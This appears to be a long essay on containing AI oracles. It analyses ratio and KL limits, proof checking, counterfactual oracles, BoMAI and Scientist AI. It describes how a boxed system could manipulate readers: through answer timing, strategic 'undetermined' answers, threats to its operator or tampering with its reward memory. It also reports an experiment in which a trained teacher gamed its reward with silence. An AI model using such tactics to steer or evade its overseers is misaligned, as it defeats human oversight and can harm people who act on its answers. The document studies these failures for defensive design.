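The test must therefore use the same readers as in actual use, and they must regard the messages in the same way. If a laboratory tested random compound numbers on chemists who knew the numbers were random, the chemists would ignore most of them, and the measured harm would be too low. The test has to use people who think the number came from the assistant. An average measured in the first month stops being valid as readers come to rely on the assistant more.

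The circumstances must match too. A recommendation for compound 600 has little effect in autumn but may decide the year's budget in spring. If the assistant can also choose when to answer, the timing counts as part of the message. With 480 possible minutes in a working day, the assistant has 480 × 1,024 options, and an average probability of one in a million across them allows a probability of about 49% for a single option. The laboratory can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

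Finally, the reference source must itself cause little harm of the kind being limited. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions often have very good or very bad results. Carey's theorems help explain why. Suppose 99 of an expert's 100 usual recommendations each save one life that the ranking ignores, and the last kills 99 people. On average the expert causes no net loss of life, but a 0.01-quantilizer might pick the fatal recommendation every time. Designers should therefore count deaths without subtracting lives saved. The bound then correctly allows for a hundredfold rise in expected deaths.

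A ratio bound also does not limit persuasion or advice-following in general, because both are common. If an expert's advice changes a chemist's mind one time in five, even a factor of 5 allows the assistant to change it every time. The bound is useful only for rare harms that the reference source causes at a rate well below 1/c.

### Limits on average divergence

Developers of language models commonly use a looser restriction. They train a model to earn a high reward and subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines as

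KL(P‖R) = Σ P(m) log(P(m) / R(m)).

The KL divergence is the average, over the messages the system sends, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each message has become. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes maximising reward under such a KL term as the standard objective for making a model's answers safer.

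A ratio bound applies to every message, whereas a KL limit applies only to the average, and a system can save up its allowance and spend it on one rare event. Let r be the probability of the event under the reference source and p its probability under the system. A limit of k nats requires

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) ≤ k,

and a system can use up the whole allowance by leaving its other behaviour in proportion. With r at one in a million and k = 5, p can be as high as 41%. The first term is then about 5.3 and the second about −0.3. A ratio bound with the same logarithm, c = e⁵, would allow only 148 in a million.

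| k, in nats | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million event under a KL limit of k | The same with a ratio bound of e^k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 5 | 41% | 148 in a million |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |

A penalty can still imply a ratio bound. If the designers subtract β × KL from the expected reward, the best possible system multiplies each reference probability by e^(U(m)/β), where U(m) is the reward for message m, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no message becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely, which is about 22,000 times for β = 0.1 and more than 10^43 times for β = 0.01. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026), which trained a small set of added inputs to make a model safer, found that stable training required an extremely small β. It also found the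 choice of reference model critical, because an early choice had tied the system to an arbitrary starting point.

If rewards have no upper limit, this ratio bound no longer holds. A scoring program can then overrate a few strange answers so much that their reward outweighs almost any penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that a KL penalty does not solve this problem when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not extremely rare.

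### When the trusted source is an imitation

The reference source is usually a model that has learned to predict what people write, because nobody can write down the exact probabilities for a human expert. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that an assistant can stay close to such an imitation without staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose a careful chemist would never recommend a certain compound, but the imitation gives it a tiny probability because it has too little data to rule it out. The imitation is close to the chemist, and the assistant can be close to the imitation, but the KL divergence of either from the chemist is infinite if it gives any probability to recommending the compound.

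Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours the simpler ones. Such a predictor can't rule out that, after something happens for the first time, people will start to pursue exactly the system's reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, this hypothesis keeps a meaningful share of the probability. A system can wait for the event and then act on the hypothesis, with only a small, one-off increase in KL divergence. This works even if the people in the data would never behave that way, and more data reduces the problem extremely slowly. No real model is an ideal predictor, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show exactly this failure.

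Their experiment shows part of it. The language model Mixtral played a student, and a system they trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher, with Mixtral as its reference model. The teacher received more reward when a sentiment program judged the student's replies more positive. With an allowance of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program scored each empty reply as neutral, which gave the teacher half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its allowance to start the silence and very little to continue it. With 10 nats, it did this less reliably.

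When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps silent like this. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher was more than 10 nats away from real teachers but within 10 nats of the model that imitates them. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, silence was about as common or more so, although the average divergence per word was lower. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence. The student was another language model, so we can't infer from the experiment how a person would respond, but the system did use its allowance to get a particular reaction from its reader.

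A more cautious imitation could solve the problem in theory. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the person it is copying. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models assigns, and with the remaining probability it asks the person what to do. They prove that if an event would be unlikely with the person in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge has an upper bound. The proof doesn't assume that the world resets after a mistake, which matters here because readers remember what they have read. The paper gives the example of a sales representative who cannot restart a relationship with a client.

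They also simulated a travel agency in which clients leave if the restaurant recommendations they receive stop matching their tastes. Over about 33,000 steps, the imitator asked for help roughly 490 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The imitator knew in advance all of the roughly half a million possibilities from which the simulated tastes were drawn, but nobody can make a comparable list of possible chemists.

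If the correct model of the chemist is among those the imitator counts as plausible, the imitator gives each message a probability no higher than the chemist's probability of sending it. A ratio bound relative to the imitator then also holds relative to the chemist, and Cohen and colleagues prove the same for KL limits. But the ideal imitator takes too much computation to run, and they know of no good approximation that large language models could use. It would also need a person available to answer its questions, and it might refuse to act without one.

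### What a short answer can still decide

A small N limits how selectively the assistant can choose, but how much harm its choice can do depends on the question. Suppose a company asks whether to release compound 417, and a "yes" would lead to thousands of deaths from addiction. Answering by coin toss would cause those deaths half the time. The ratio bound for one bit lets the assistant make them at most twice as likely, which is a probability of 1, so the bound rules out nothing. Short answers are much safer for questions on which a random answer would almost never do harm, such as which of two harmless compounds to test first.

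Readers can also get around the restriction by asking many questions. A chemist who wants a paragraph of text can ask whether its first bit is 1, then its second, and so on. At 5 bits per character, a 600-character paragraph takes 3,000 yes-or-no questions, and no single answer would look unusual. An interface that doesn't limit the number of questions therefore doesn't effectively limit the length of the message. With a limit of one question a day, the same paragraph would take more than eight years.

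An oracle can also influence people less obviously, by answering "undetermined". Suppose a research institute has twelve lines of work and each month asks whether one of them will lead to a treatment. After a "yes" it continues the work, and after an "undetermined" it moves the money elsewhere. An oracle could steer the institute toward one line by answering "undetermined" to the other eleven questions, without recommending anything or making a claim that later turns out false. With three possible answers each month, there are 3¹², or about 531,000, possible sequences over the year. If an outcome has an average probability of one in a million across those sequences, choosing among them could raise its probability to up to 53%.

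The institute would find this hard to detect. Events can prove a "yes" wrong, but they rarely prove that an oracle had enough information to say "yes". The institute could mix in questions whose answers it already knows, although a capable oracle might recognise them and answer those properly. It could also decide in advance that "undetermined" leaves the money where it is. That would stop the oracle from moving money by withholding answers, but not by answering "no".

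An honest oracle can have a similar effect. New lines of research have little evidence behind them, so "undetermined" will often be the right answer. If the institute treats that answer as a reason to stop, it will gradually move its money into subjects that are already well studied.

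## Check answers by machine before people act on them

When an oracle answers a mathematical question, it can supply a proof with its answer, and a simple program can check the proof before anyone relies on it. By contrast, an institute that asks an oracle a question about medical research may wait ten years to learn whether a "yes" was right.

A formal proof is a list of statements in an exact language. Each statement must either be an axiom, which is an assumption agreed on in advance, or follow from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. A proof checker is a program that reads the list and rejects the proof at the first statement that breaks the rules. People may need centuries to find a proof that a computer can check in minutes.

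### A verdict without an argument

The strictest design of this sort is a thought experiment called the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle. Its name comes from the axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. It works in five steps:

1. People choose a statement and write it in the formal language.
2. The isolated system looks for a proof and sends its attempt to the checker.
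3. The checker accepts or rejects the attempt.
4. The reader sees only the verdict, a 1 or a 0, at a time fixed in advance.
5. The operators destroy the checker with thermite.

No one reads the proof. This matters because most theorems have many proofs, so a system could choose a valid one that carries a message to its readers. The verdict carries at most one bit, which the system can't choose freely. It can turn a 1 into a 0 by withholding a proof, but it can't get a 1 for a statement that has no proof.

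The guarantee for a statement s and an attempted proof p is

if the checker accepts p as a proof of s, then s follows from the axioms.

This holds for every p, however clever or hostile the system that wrote it, as long as the checker works. A hostile system might look for a bug in the checker, so designers keep the checker small and can run several checkers written by different people.

A reader learns much less from a 0. The statement may be false, or true but impossible to prove from these axioms. The proof may also be too hard to find, or the system may have found it and withheld it. No machine could remove this doubt for every statement, as *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* explains for the standard axioms about whole numbers. If a computer program stops, the axioms can prove that it does, through a long proof that works through its steps. So if the axioms can't prove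 that a program stops, it runs forever. A machine that could always tell whether a statement is provable could therefore also tell whether any program stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

As with "undetermined" answers, readers should decide beforehand that a 0 changes nothing, or the system could steer them by withholding proofs.

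### What people still have to decide

The oracle is much less useful than it first appears because someone has to choose the statement. Researchers seldom know exactly which theorem they need, since most of their work is thinking of it. They would get far more from a system that proposed theorems, but then they would be reading text it composed. An outline of a new theory can change what researchers build even if every theorem in it is true.

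The formal statement must also capture what people wanted to know, and someone must then decide what to do with the result. Both problems come up in the laboratory as soon as the chemists ask the sealed assistant for a proof.

Suppose they worry that someone could turn compound 417 into a nerve agent. They write down 300 reaction rules, a list of common ingredients and a list of 50 banned substances, and ask for a proof of this statement:

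Starting from compound 417 and the common ingredients, no sequence of eight or fewer listed reactions produces a banned substance.

There are about 66 billion billion sequences of eight reactions, far too many to try one by one, but a proof can cover huge groups of them at once. For example, reactions do not create new kinds of atom, so if neither compound 417 nor any of the ingredients contains phosphorus, no sequence can produce a banned substance that does.

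The assistant finds a proof and the checker accepts it. The chemists now know that the statement follows from their rules, but not whether their 300 rules include every reaction that matters, or whether somebody could make a nerve agent in nine steps. They could improve the lists and ask again. But even a correct verdict would not prevent deaths from addiction to compound 417 itself, because the chemists asked only what people could make from it.

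A formal statement about addiction would be much harder to write, because it would have to describe how brains respond to the compound, who gets hold of it and what they do next. Even if the laboratory knew that compound 417 would relieve 10,000 patients and kill 200 people, it would still have to decide whether that was acceptable. A computer could apply a rule to make any compound that relieves at least 50 patients for each death, but a person would have chosen the number 50.

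Checking a proof is much easier than checking that an answer is harmless, because a proof's validity depends only on the proof, the axioms and the rules. Whether an answer is harmless also depends on its readers. Even a correct verdict of 1 can do harm if the head of the group takes it to mean that compound 417 is safe.

### Answers that are programs

The provability oracle discards its proofs, but a laboratory may want something it can use, such as a program. In the 1990s the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code, a way to run programs without trusting the strangers who supply them. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may read only its own part of memory. A stranger sends a program and a proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's computer uses the program to derive a formula that, if true, guarantees that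 every run obeys the policy. It runs the program only after checking that the proof establishes the formula.

Someone who alters the program on its way to the owner cannot make the computer accept a program that breaks the policy. The computer derives the formula from the program that arrives, so either the proof no longer fits that formula and the computer rejects the program, or the proof still fits and the altered program also obeys the policy.

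The chemists could ask the assistant for a program to control a heater, with a policy that the program must never order a temperature above 80 degrees. They could then run the program without reading it. The program could still follow the policy but heat so slowly that the experiment fails, or display a message that recommends compound 600. A stricter policy could forbid messages. But no policy about the program's commands can stop a chemist from trusting the assistant more about which compound to make after months of faultless heating.

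### Why no program can detect every harm

The chemists might prefer a checker that examined any program and reported whether running it would harm somebody. Manuel Alfonseca and his co-authors argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that nobody can build one. Suppose a checker H always finishes and always gives the right answer. Take any program T and write a new program, Q, with two instructions:

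1. Run T in a simulation that cannot harm anyone.
2. If T stops, do something that harms people.

Q harms people exactly when T stops, so we could find out whether T stops by asking H about Q. We could do this for every T. Turing proved that this is impossible, so H cannot exist.

The proof is valid, but it does not show that every form of containment must fail, because H has to be right about every possible program. The halting problem does not prevent a checker from doing what proof-carrying code does, which is to accept only programs that come with a proof of good behaviour and reject all others, including many harmless ones.

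In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but he grants that simple cases are different, such as a fixed tic-tac-toe program whose source code people can verify. His argument concerns what he considers the hardest case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself.

Undecidability matters even less for a system that can show only compound numbers. The system has only 1,024 possible messages, so some table correctly labels each one "harmful" or "harmless" for a particular set of readers and circumstances, and a computer could look up any answer instantly. But the laboratory can't write that table, because nobody knows the correct labels and computer science can't supply them.

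### Proofs about a world with people in it

Some researchers want to extend proofs from programs to their effects on the world. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI systems should write programs along with proofs that the programs meet requirements people have set. People could check each proof with a much simpler program, so they would not have to trust the AI or understand how it found the proof.

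David Dalrymple and his co-authors developed a broader framework the following year in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may establish a limit on a probability, such as

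P(the system violates the specification, according to the world model) ≤ ε.

If the system gives advice, its world model must represent the people who take that advice. Suppose that making a certain compound injures someone 1% of the time. The model assumes that a chemist who sees the compound's number on the screen will usually spot the danger, and will make the compound at most 2% of the time. The verifier can then prove that showing the number causes an injury with a probability of at most 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 in 10,000. After a year of good recommendations, the chemists stop looking for dangers and make 90% of the compounds they are shown. The true probability is now 90 in 10,000, which is 45 times the proven limit. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about how often chemists make the compound is no longer true.

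To be useful, the model has to include assumptions about what the chemist won't do. If the chemist could do anything, they might mix explosives for no reason, and the verifier would have to reject every system, including a blank screen. Only evidence about real readers can show whether the model rules out the right behaviour.

Andrew Dickson objected to this whole programme in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification. He argued that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, so a proof can guarantee only what its model captures. He said the AI threats that worry people most involve biology and human society, which are too complex to model well enough. Even with a good model, he argued, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. He also doubted that better AI would remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

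Dalrymple and his co-authors accept that their guarantees hold only relative to a model. The model can include uncertainty, and they see it as an advantage that other people can inspect and criticise its assumptions. Engineers approve bridges in much the same way, using imperfect models and generous safety margins. A developer can also choose only tasks for which good models exist.

These replies seem convincing for the heater, because physicists understand heat well and the laboratory can add a margin for a faulty thermometer. They are much weaker for advice. An engineer knows roughly how far a steel beam may fall short of its rated strength, but nobody has comparable figures for how a chemist will respond to a message from a system she trusts. Her response may also change because the system has been reliable so far, which isn't true of steel in a bridge. Dickson is therefore mostly right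 about readers. Writing down the 2% would still help the laboratory, because its managers could count how often the chemists follow the screen and stop using the proof when the figure rises.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

In mathematics, people now receive far more machine-written answers than they can read. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased model produced them after being set to work on about 4,000 problems, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it is sharing versions of "many of the proofs" in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores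 y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. All three were among the manuscripts without Lean proofs, thezvi notes. The company also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Proof checkers catch sign errors, so the episode supports checking by machine. It is weak evidence of how many errors remain, because hardly anyone had had time to read the other manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

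Even when a Lean proof exists, it may not be a proof of what people have read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how this can happen with a school-level example. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

A chatbot was asked to rewrite an incorrect proof in Lean. The proof was meant to show that p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1) is never negative when x is at least −1, but it factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot found the correct factorisation and produced a valid Lean proof of the claim. Someone who saw only that the check had passed might conclude that the original argument was right.

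Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written paper and the Lean code in the proof that OpenAI announced in September for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest estimate in the Lean code is weaker because it needs five. A mathematician who borrows the paper's estimate is relying on something that no machine has checked. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. The team needed two weeks of detailed work to notice the mismatch, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*.

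In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. It described the result as part of another famous problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile essay that followed the release of the Lean code, argues that the company proved only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem explicitly excludes this form unless the proof also establishes further properties. No proof checker can settle this dispute, because both sides could accept every line of the code and still disagree about whether the proved statement answers the original question.

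The closest real counterpart to the provability oracle is a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the 17-million-line proof on 20 November, having found it with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several proof checkers the next day. The example strictly meets the first step, because people had chosen the question more than a century before the system existed. Somebody still had to confirm that the statement at the top of the code was the real hypothesis, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reported that nobody outside the team had yet announced doing so. Alpöge admitted that he did not fully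 understand the proof, and warned that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so the verdict changed few minds. They expect to spend months studying the proof because they want its ideas. A provability oracle would have destroyed the proof's 17 million lines and returned only a 1, to indicate that a proof exists.

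## Remove the system's reason to influence its readers

Machines can check proofs, but they can't check the answers to most questions people would ask an oracle. For those questions, designers can try to make sure that the system gains nothing by influencing the people who read its answers. Such a guarantee is an incentive property, so it does not limit how the answers affect readers.

The idea addresses the fear behind the AI-box games. A system with no reason to talk its way out might never try, however persuasive it could be. Designers would also not need to keep its answers short.

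### Rewards only for hidden answers

Suppose the laboratory asks an oracle how many compounds its chemists will make this year from the family of compound 600. Call the true number F and the oracle's answer o. An oracle rewarded for accuracy could name a number that the head of the group adopts as her target, and then be rewarded when the chemists reach it.

The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed alongside the low-bandwidth oracle, cannot profit in this way. After it answers, a random draw decides whether to hide the answer, with some small probability. If the draw lets the answer through, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read it. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for coming close. The reward is

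R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 for a hidden answer and 0 for one that people read. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. One such rule is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². It gives an expected reward of

E(R) = −P(I = 1) × [Var(F | I = 1) + (E(F | I = 1) − o)²].

The variance, Var, measures how widely F scatters around its expected value. Neither the variance nor E(F | I = 1) depends on o, because nobody reads o when I = 1. The oracle can therefore improve only the last term, and its best answer is o = E(F | I = 1), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. A message that tricked the chemists into releasing the oracle would earn nothing, because they see the message only after the oracle has received a reward of zero.

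The argument fails if the oracle can influence the random draw or the automatic scorer, which is the only reader of a hidden answer. Scoring also requires a real result to compare with the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer stays hidden.

People must also avoid putting the same question to a second oracle when the first oracle's answer disappears. Otherwise the first oracle's best answer would be a forecast for a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, when they want a forecast for a world in which they read neither.

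Since the oracle learns only from hidden answers, it learns slowly. If the laboratory asked one question each working day and hid 1% of the answers, it would get two or three scored answers a year. Hiding more answers would speed up learning but leave the chemists with fewer to use.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) avoids this loss by hiding the answer only in the oracle's calculations. The oracle works out the best answer for an imaginary world in which people always see a blank screen, then shows that answer to real people. It has to predict how people behave in front of a blank screen, although its records contain no such case. Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question.

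### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a counterfactual oracle on 26 fictional companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If investors and customers saw the forecast, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 with the forecast hidden therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6.

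The oracle was a small neural network that learned only from hidden forecasts. Its average squared error on those fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. A perfectly trained oracle predicts the profit x that the company would make if nobody read the forecast, but under the experiment's rules, the company makes 0.7x + 0.6x = 1.3x after publication. The forecast is therefore wrong by 0.3x, and the average of (0.3x)² over the 26 companies is about 19.

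Publication also raised profits by 30%. The oracle had nothing to gain from this, but it happened anyway.

Juan Perdomo and his co-authors introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for forecasts that change what they forecast. Suppose the developers retrain the oracle on published results to reduce the remaining error. For the company that would make 6 on its own, the forecast rises from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88 and 9.53, because each forecast raises the profit that the next one is trained to match. It settles at 10.5, where forecast and profit agree. Perdomo and his co-authors call such a forecast stable, and they proved that repeated retraining leads to one if people react weakly enough and the measure of error meets certain conditions.

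| Oracle | Forecast for a company that would make 6 | Its profit after publication | Average squared error, hidden forecasts | Average squared error, published forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden forecasts | 6 | 7.8 | 0 | About 19 |
| Retrained on published forecasts | 10.5 | 10.5 | About 120 | 0 |

Retraining the oracle makes its published forecasts perfectly accurate and raises profits by 75%. Each round of training only fits the oracle to the latest results, which earlier forecasts have already inflated, and never rewards it for raising profits. Developers who looked only at the public record would think the retrained oracle was the better one.

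Some questions have more than one answer that would come true if the oracle gave it. Suppose the chemists ask whether the head of the group will fund the family of compound 600, and she funds whatever the oracle predicts she will fund. "Yes" and "no" would then both prove correct, so a reward for accuracy favors neither. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that an oracle in this position is determining the outcome more than describing it. A counterfactual oracle doesn't have this choice of answers, because its best answer is whatever she would do without reading it.

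A counterfactual oracle is also better suited to giving warnings. Holtman notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can keep from coming true. Suppose an oracle forecasts five accidents, the chemists repair the ventilation, and only one accident happens. An oracle scored on published forecasts would lose reward for this useful warning. A counterfactual oracle would still answer "five", though its readers would need to understand that this means five accidents if nobody read the forecast.

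### A sealed room with the operator inside

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, let a person read every answer but end the system's rewards before that person can affect the outside world. Their system, Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), is a reinforcement learner, so it chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. It is "myopic" because it considers only rewards from the current session.

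The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it shows text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the remaining steps earn no reward. The computer has no outside connection and runs a formally verified operating system, so the design relies partly on an isolation proof.

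Cohen and colleagues describe the arrangement with a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing can directly affect another. During an episode, arrows run from BoMAI's text to the state of the room, and from the room to the operator's replies and rewards. Arrows connect the room with the outside world only between episodes. For a message to influence the current episode's rewards through the outside world, its effects would have to leave the room and return before the episode ended, and the diagram contains no such path. BoMAI therefore gains nothing by changing the outside world.

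A human mentor chooses BoMAI's actions in some early episodes, whenever BoMAI expects to learn enough from this. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor takes over less and less often and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. But BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternative worlds, so nobody can build it. Cohen and colleagues hope that its safety features will carry over to practical systems.

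### Why a good diagram is not enough

The diagram shows where BoMAI's rewards really come from, but BoMAI has to learn this from experience, and it might learn something else that fits its experience equally well. The computer stores each reward in its memory, so BoMAI could learn to treat the number in memory as its reward, instead of the number the operator typed. The two agree as long as nobody tampers with the memory. But a system that treated the stored number as its reward could expect to gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside that later changed that number. Cohen and colleagues warn that "nice" properties of a causal diagram do not by themselves show that a system will behave "nicely".

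The proposed remedy is to make BoMAI favour world-models that need little memory. A world-model is a program that predicts the operator's replies and rewards. It can use only ℓ cells of memory during an episode, but its memory between episodes is unlimited. BoMAI initially gives each world-model a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a world-model that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight. This favours world-models that treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and simulate events there only afterwards.

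Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts correspond to something real that BoMAI's messages in that episode cannot affect by way of the outside world. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that any sufficiently accurate world-model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true world-model does. With this assumption they prove the Eventual Benignity theorem:

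lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always uses a benign world-model) = 1.

The proof combines the assumption with two facts about learning. With enough experience, BoMAI's preferred world-model becomes accurate. If β is small enough, that world-model also very probably eventually needs no more memory than the true one. By the assumption, an accurate world-model that needs so little memory must be benign.

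The assumption seems plausible, because modeling a room and the world around it should take more memory than modeling the room alone. But the room contains an operator, and an accurate model of the operator must already include much of what the operator knows about the world, so the extra memory might be small. Any difference is enough for the theorem, but a smaller difference requires a smaller β, which also penalizes the true world-model and so is likely to slow BoMAI's learning.

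Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence in ten simulated control tasks. For each task, they took the smallest neural network that performed above the median. A task with two variables needed a network 20 units wide, while a task with 24 variables needed 1,600. The relationship between variables and width was loose, since another task with 24 variables needed only 400. They call the evidence preliminary. None of the comparisons tested whether adding an outside world to the same environment takes more memory.

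The theorem also does not establish how long BoMAI takes to settle on a benign world-model. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there.

### The operator leaves with the text in mind

Even if BoMAI has a benign world-model and the theorem's assumptions all hold, the operator still leaves the room remembering BoMAI's text. We can conclude that BoMAI gains nothing from what the operator does next, but not that the operator's actions are harmless. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI can affect the outside world by making the operator "its agent", knowingly or unknowingly. If the operator asked for the best painkiller and read "417", people could die of addiction, just as they did when the chemists used the sealed assistant.

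Inside the room, BoMAI has a strong reason to influence its reader, because the operator decides the rewards. Cohen and colleagues point out that this rewards BoMAI for being convincing, and for being correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. They do not consider this dangerous, because people can discover a faulty answer, return better prepared, and ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal. This makes sense when people discover mistakes quickly and before they do much harm, but a convincing and wrong assessment of compound 417's safety could kill people before anyone returned to the room.

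BoMAI might also threaten to harm the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. That works because the operator knows about the threat, but an operator who believes bad advice has no such reason to hold back.

Their 2021 paper describes two variants meant to produce correct answers, not just convincing ones. In one, two systems in the same room argue for opposite answers to a question, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the operator reads BoMAI's text and then states a probability, c, that some event will happen. BoMAI scores log c if the event happens and log(1 − c) if it does not. If the operator says 90%, BoMAI scores about −0.1 if the event happens and −2.3 if it doesn't. BoMAI forecasts the event as if its own messages did not affect the outcome,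 so it does not expect to gain by making the event happen.

This variant still rewards BoMAI for changing what the operator believes, but only if the operator's predictions improve. That seems a better aim than removing every reason to influence readers, since people consult an oracle to learn more. The operator could still use an accurate belief to do harm.

In each version, BoMAI considers only the current episode, so it has no reason to give good answers in one episode to win trust that it can exploit in a later one. A system that collects rewards over many sessions might have such a reason, and a theorem on cultivating reliance describes when it would.

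### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation, propose Scientist AI, a system that would not seek rewards. An early version of the proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), suggested a training objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as pursuing intelligence while limiting a system's goals and its means of acting. Fortune (2026) reported that such a system would not optimise for users' satisfaction or try to persuade them.

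The central component of LawZero's Scientist AI, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. The training data separate facts about the world from records of what people have said. If a supplier wrote "compound 417 is safe", the data would record that the supplier made this claim, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether it was true. LawZero hopes this separation will stop the Predictor from imitating the goals and deceptions in human writing.

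*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the incentive property, consequence-invariance, as a property of training. Training may depend only on a fixed dataset and the designers' starting probabilities. Nothing that happens because of a released prediction may affect the training or the choice of later Predictors.

LawZero illustrates the problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. He can ensure his prediction is accurate by forecasting a defeat and playing badly. A Predictor that trains on a fixed dataset can't improve its score this way, because its answers don't change the data.

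Scientist AI also includes a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to compare the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. The guardrail releases an answer only if

log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≤ α,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)) and the designers choose α. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor expects a 30% chance of harm if it answers. If the chance without an answer were 1%, the difference would be about 3.7, which means that the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. The system would return "noprediction" instead of a probability.

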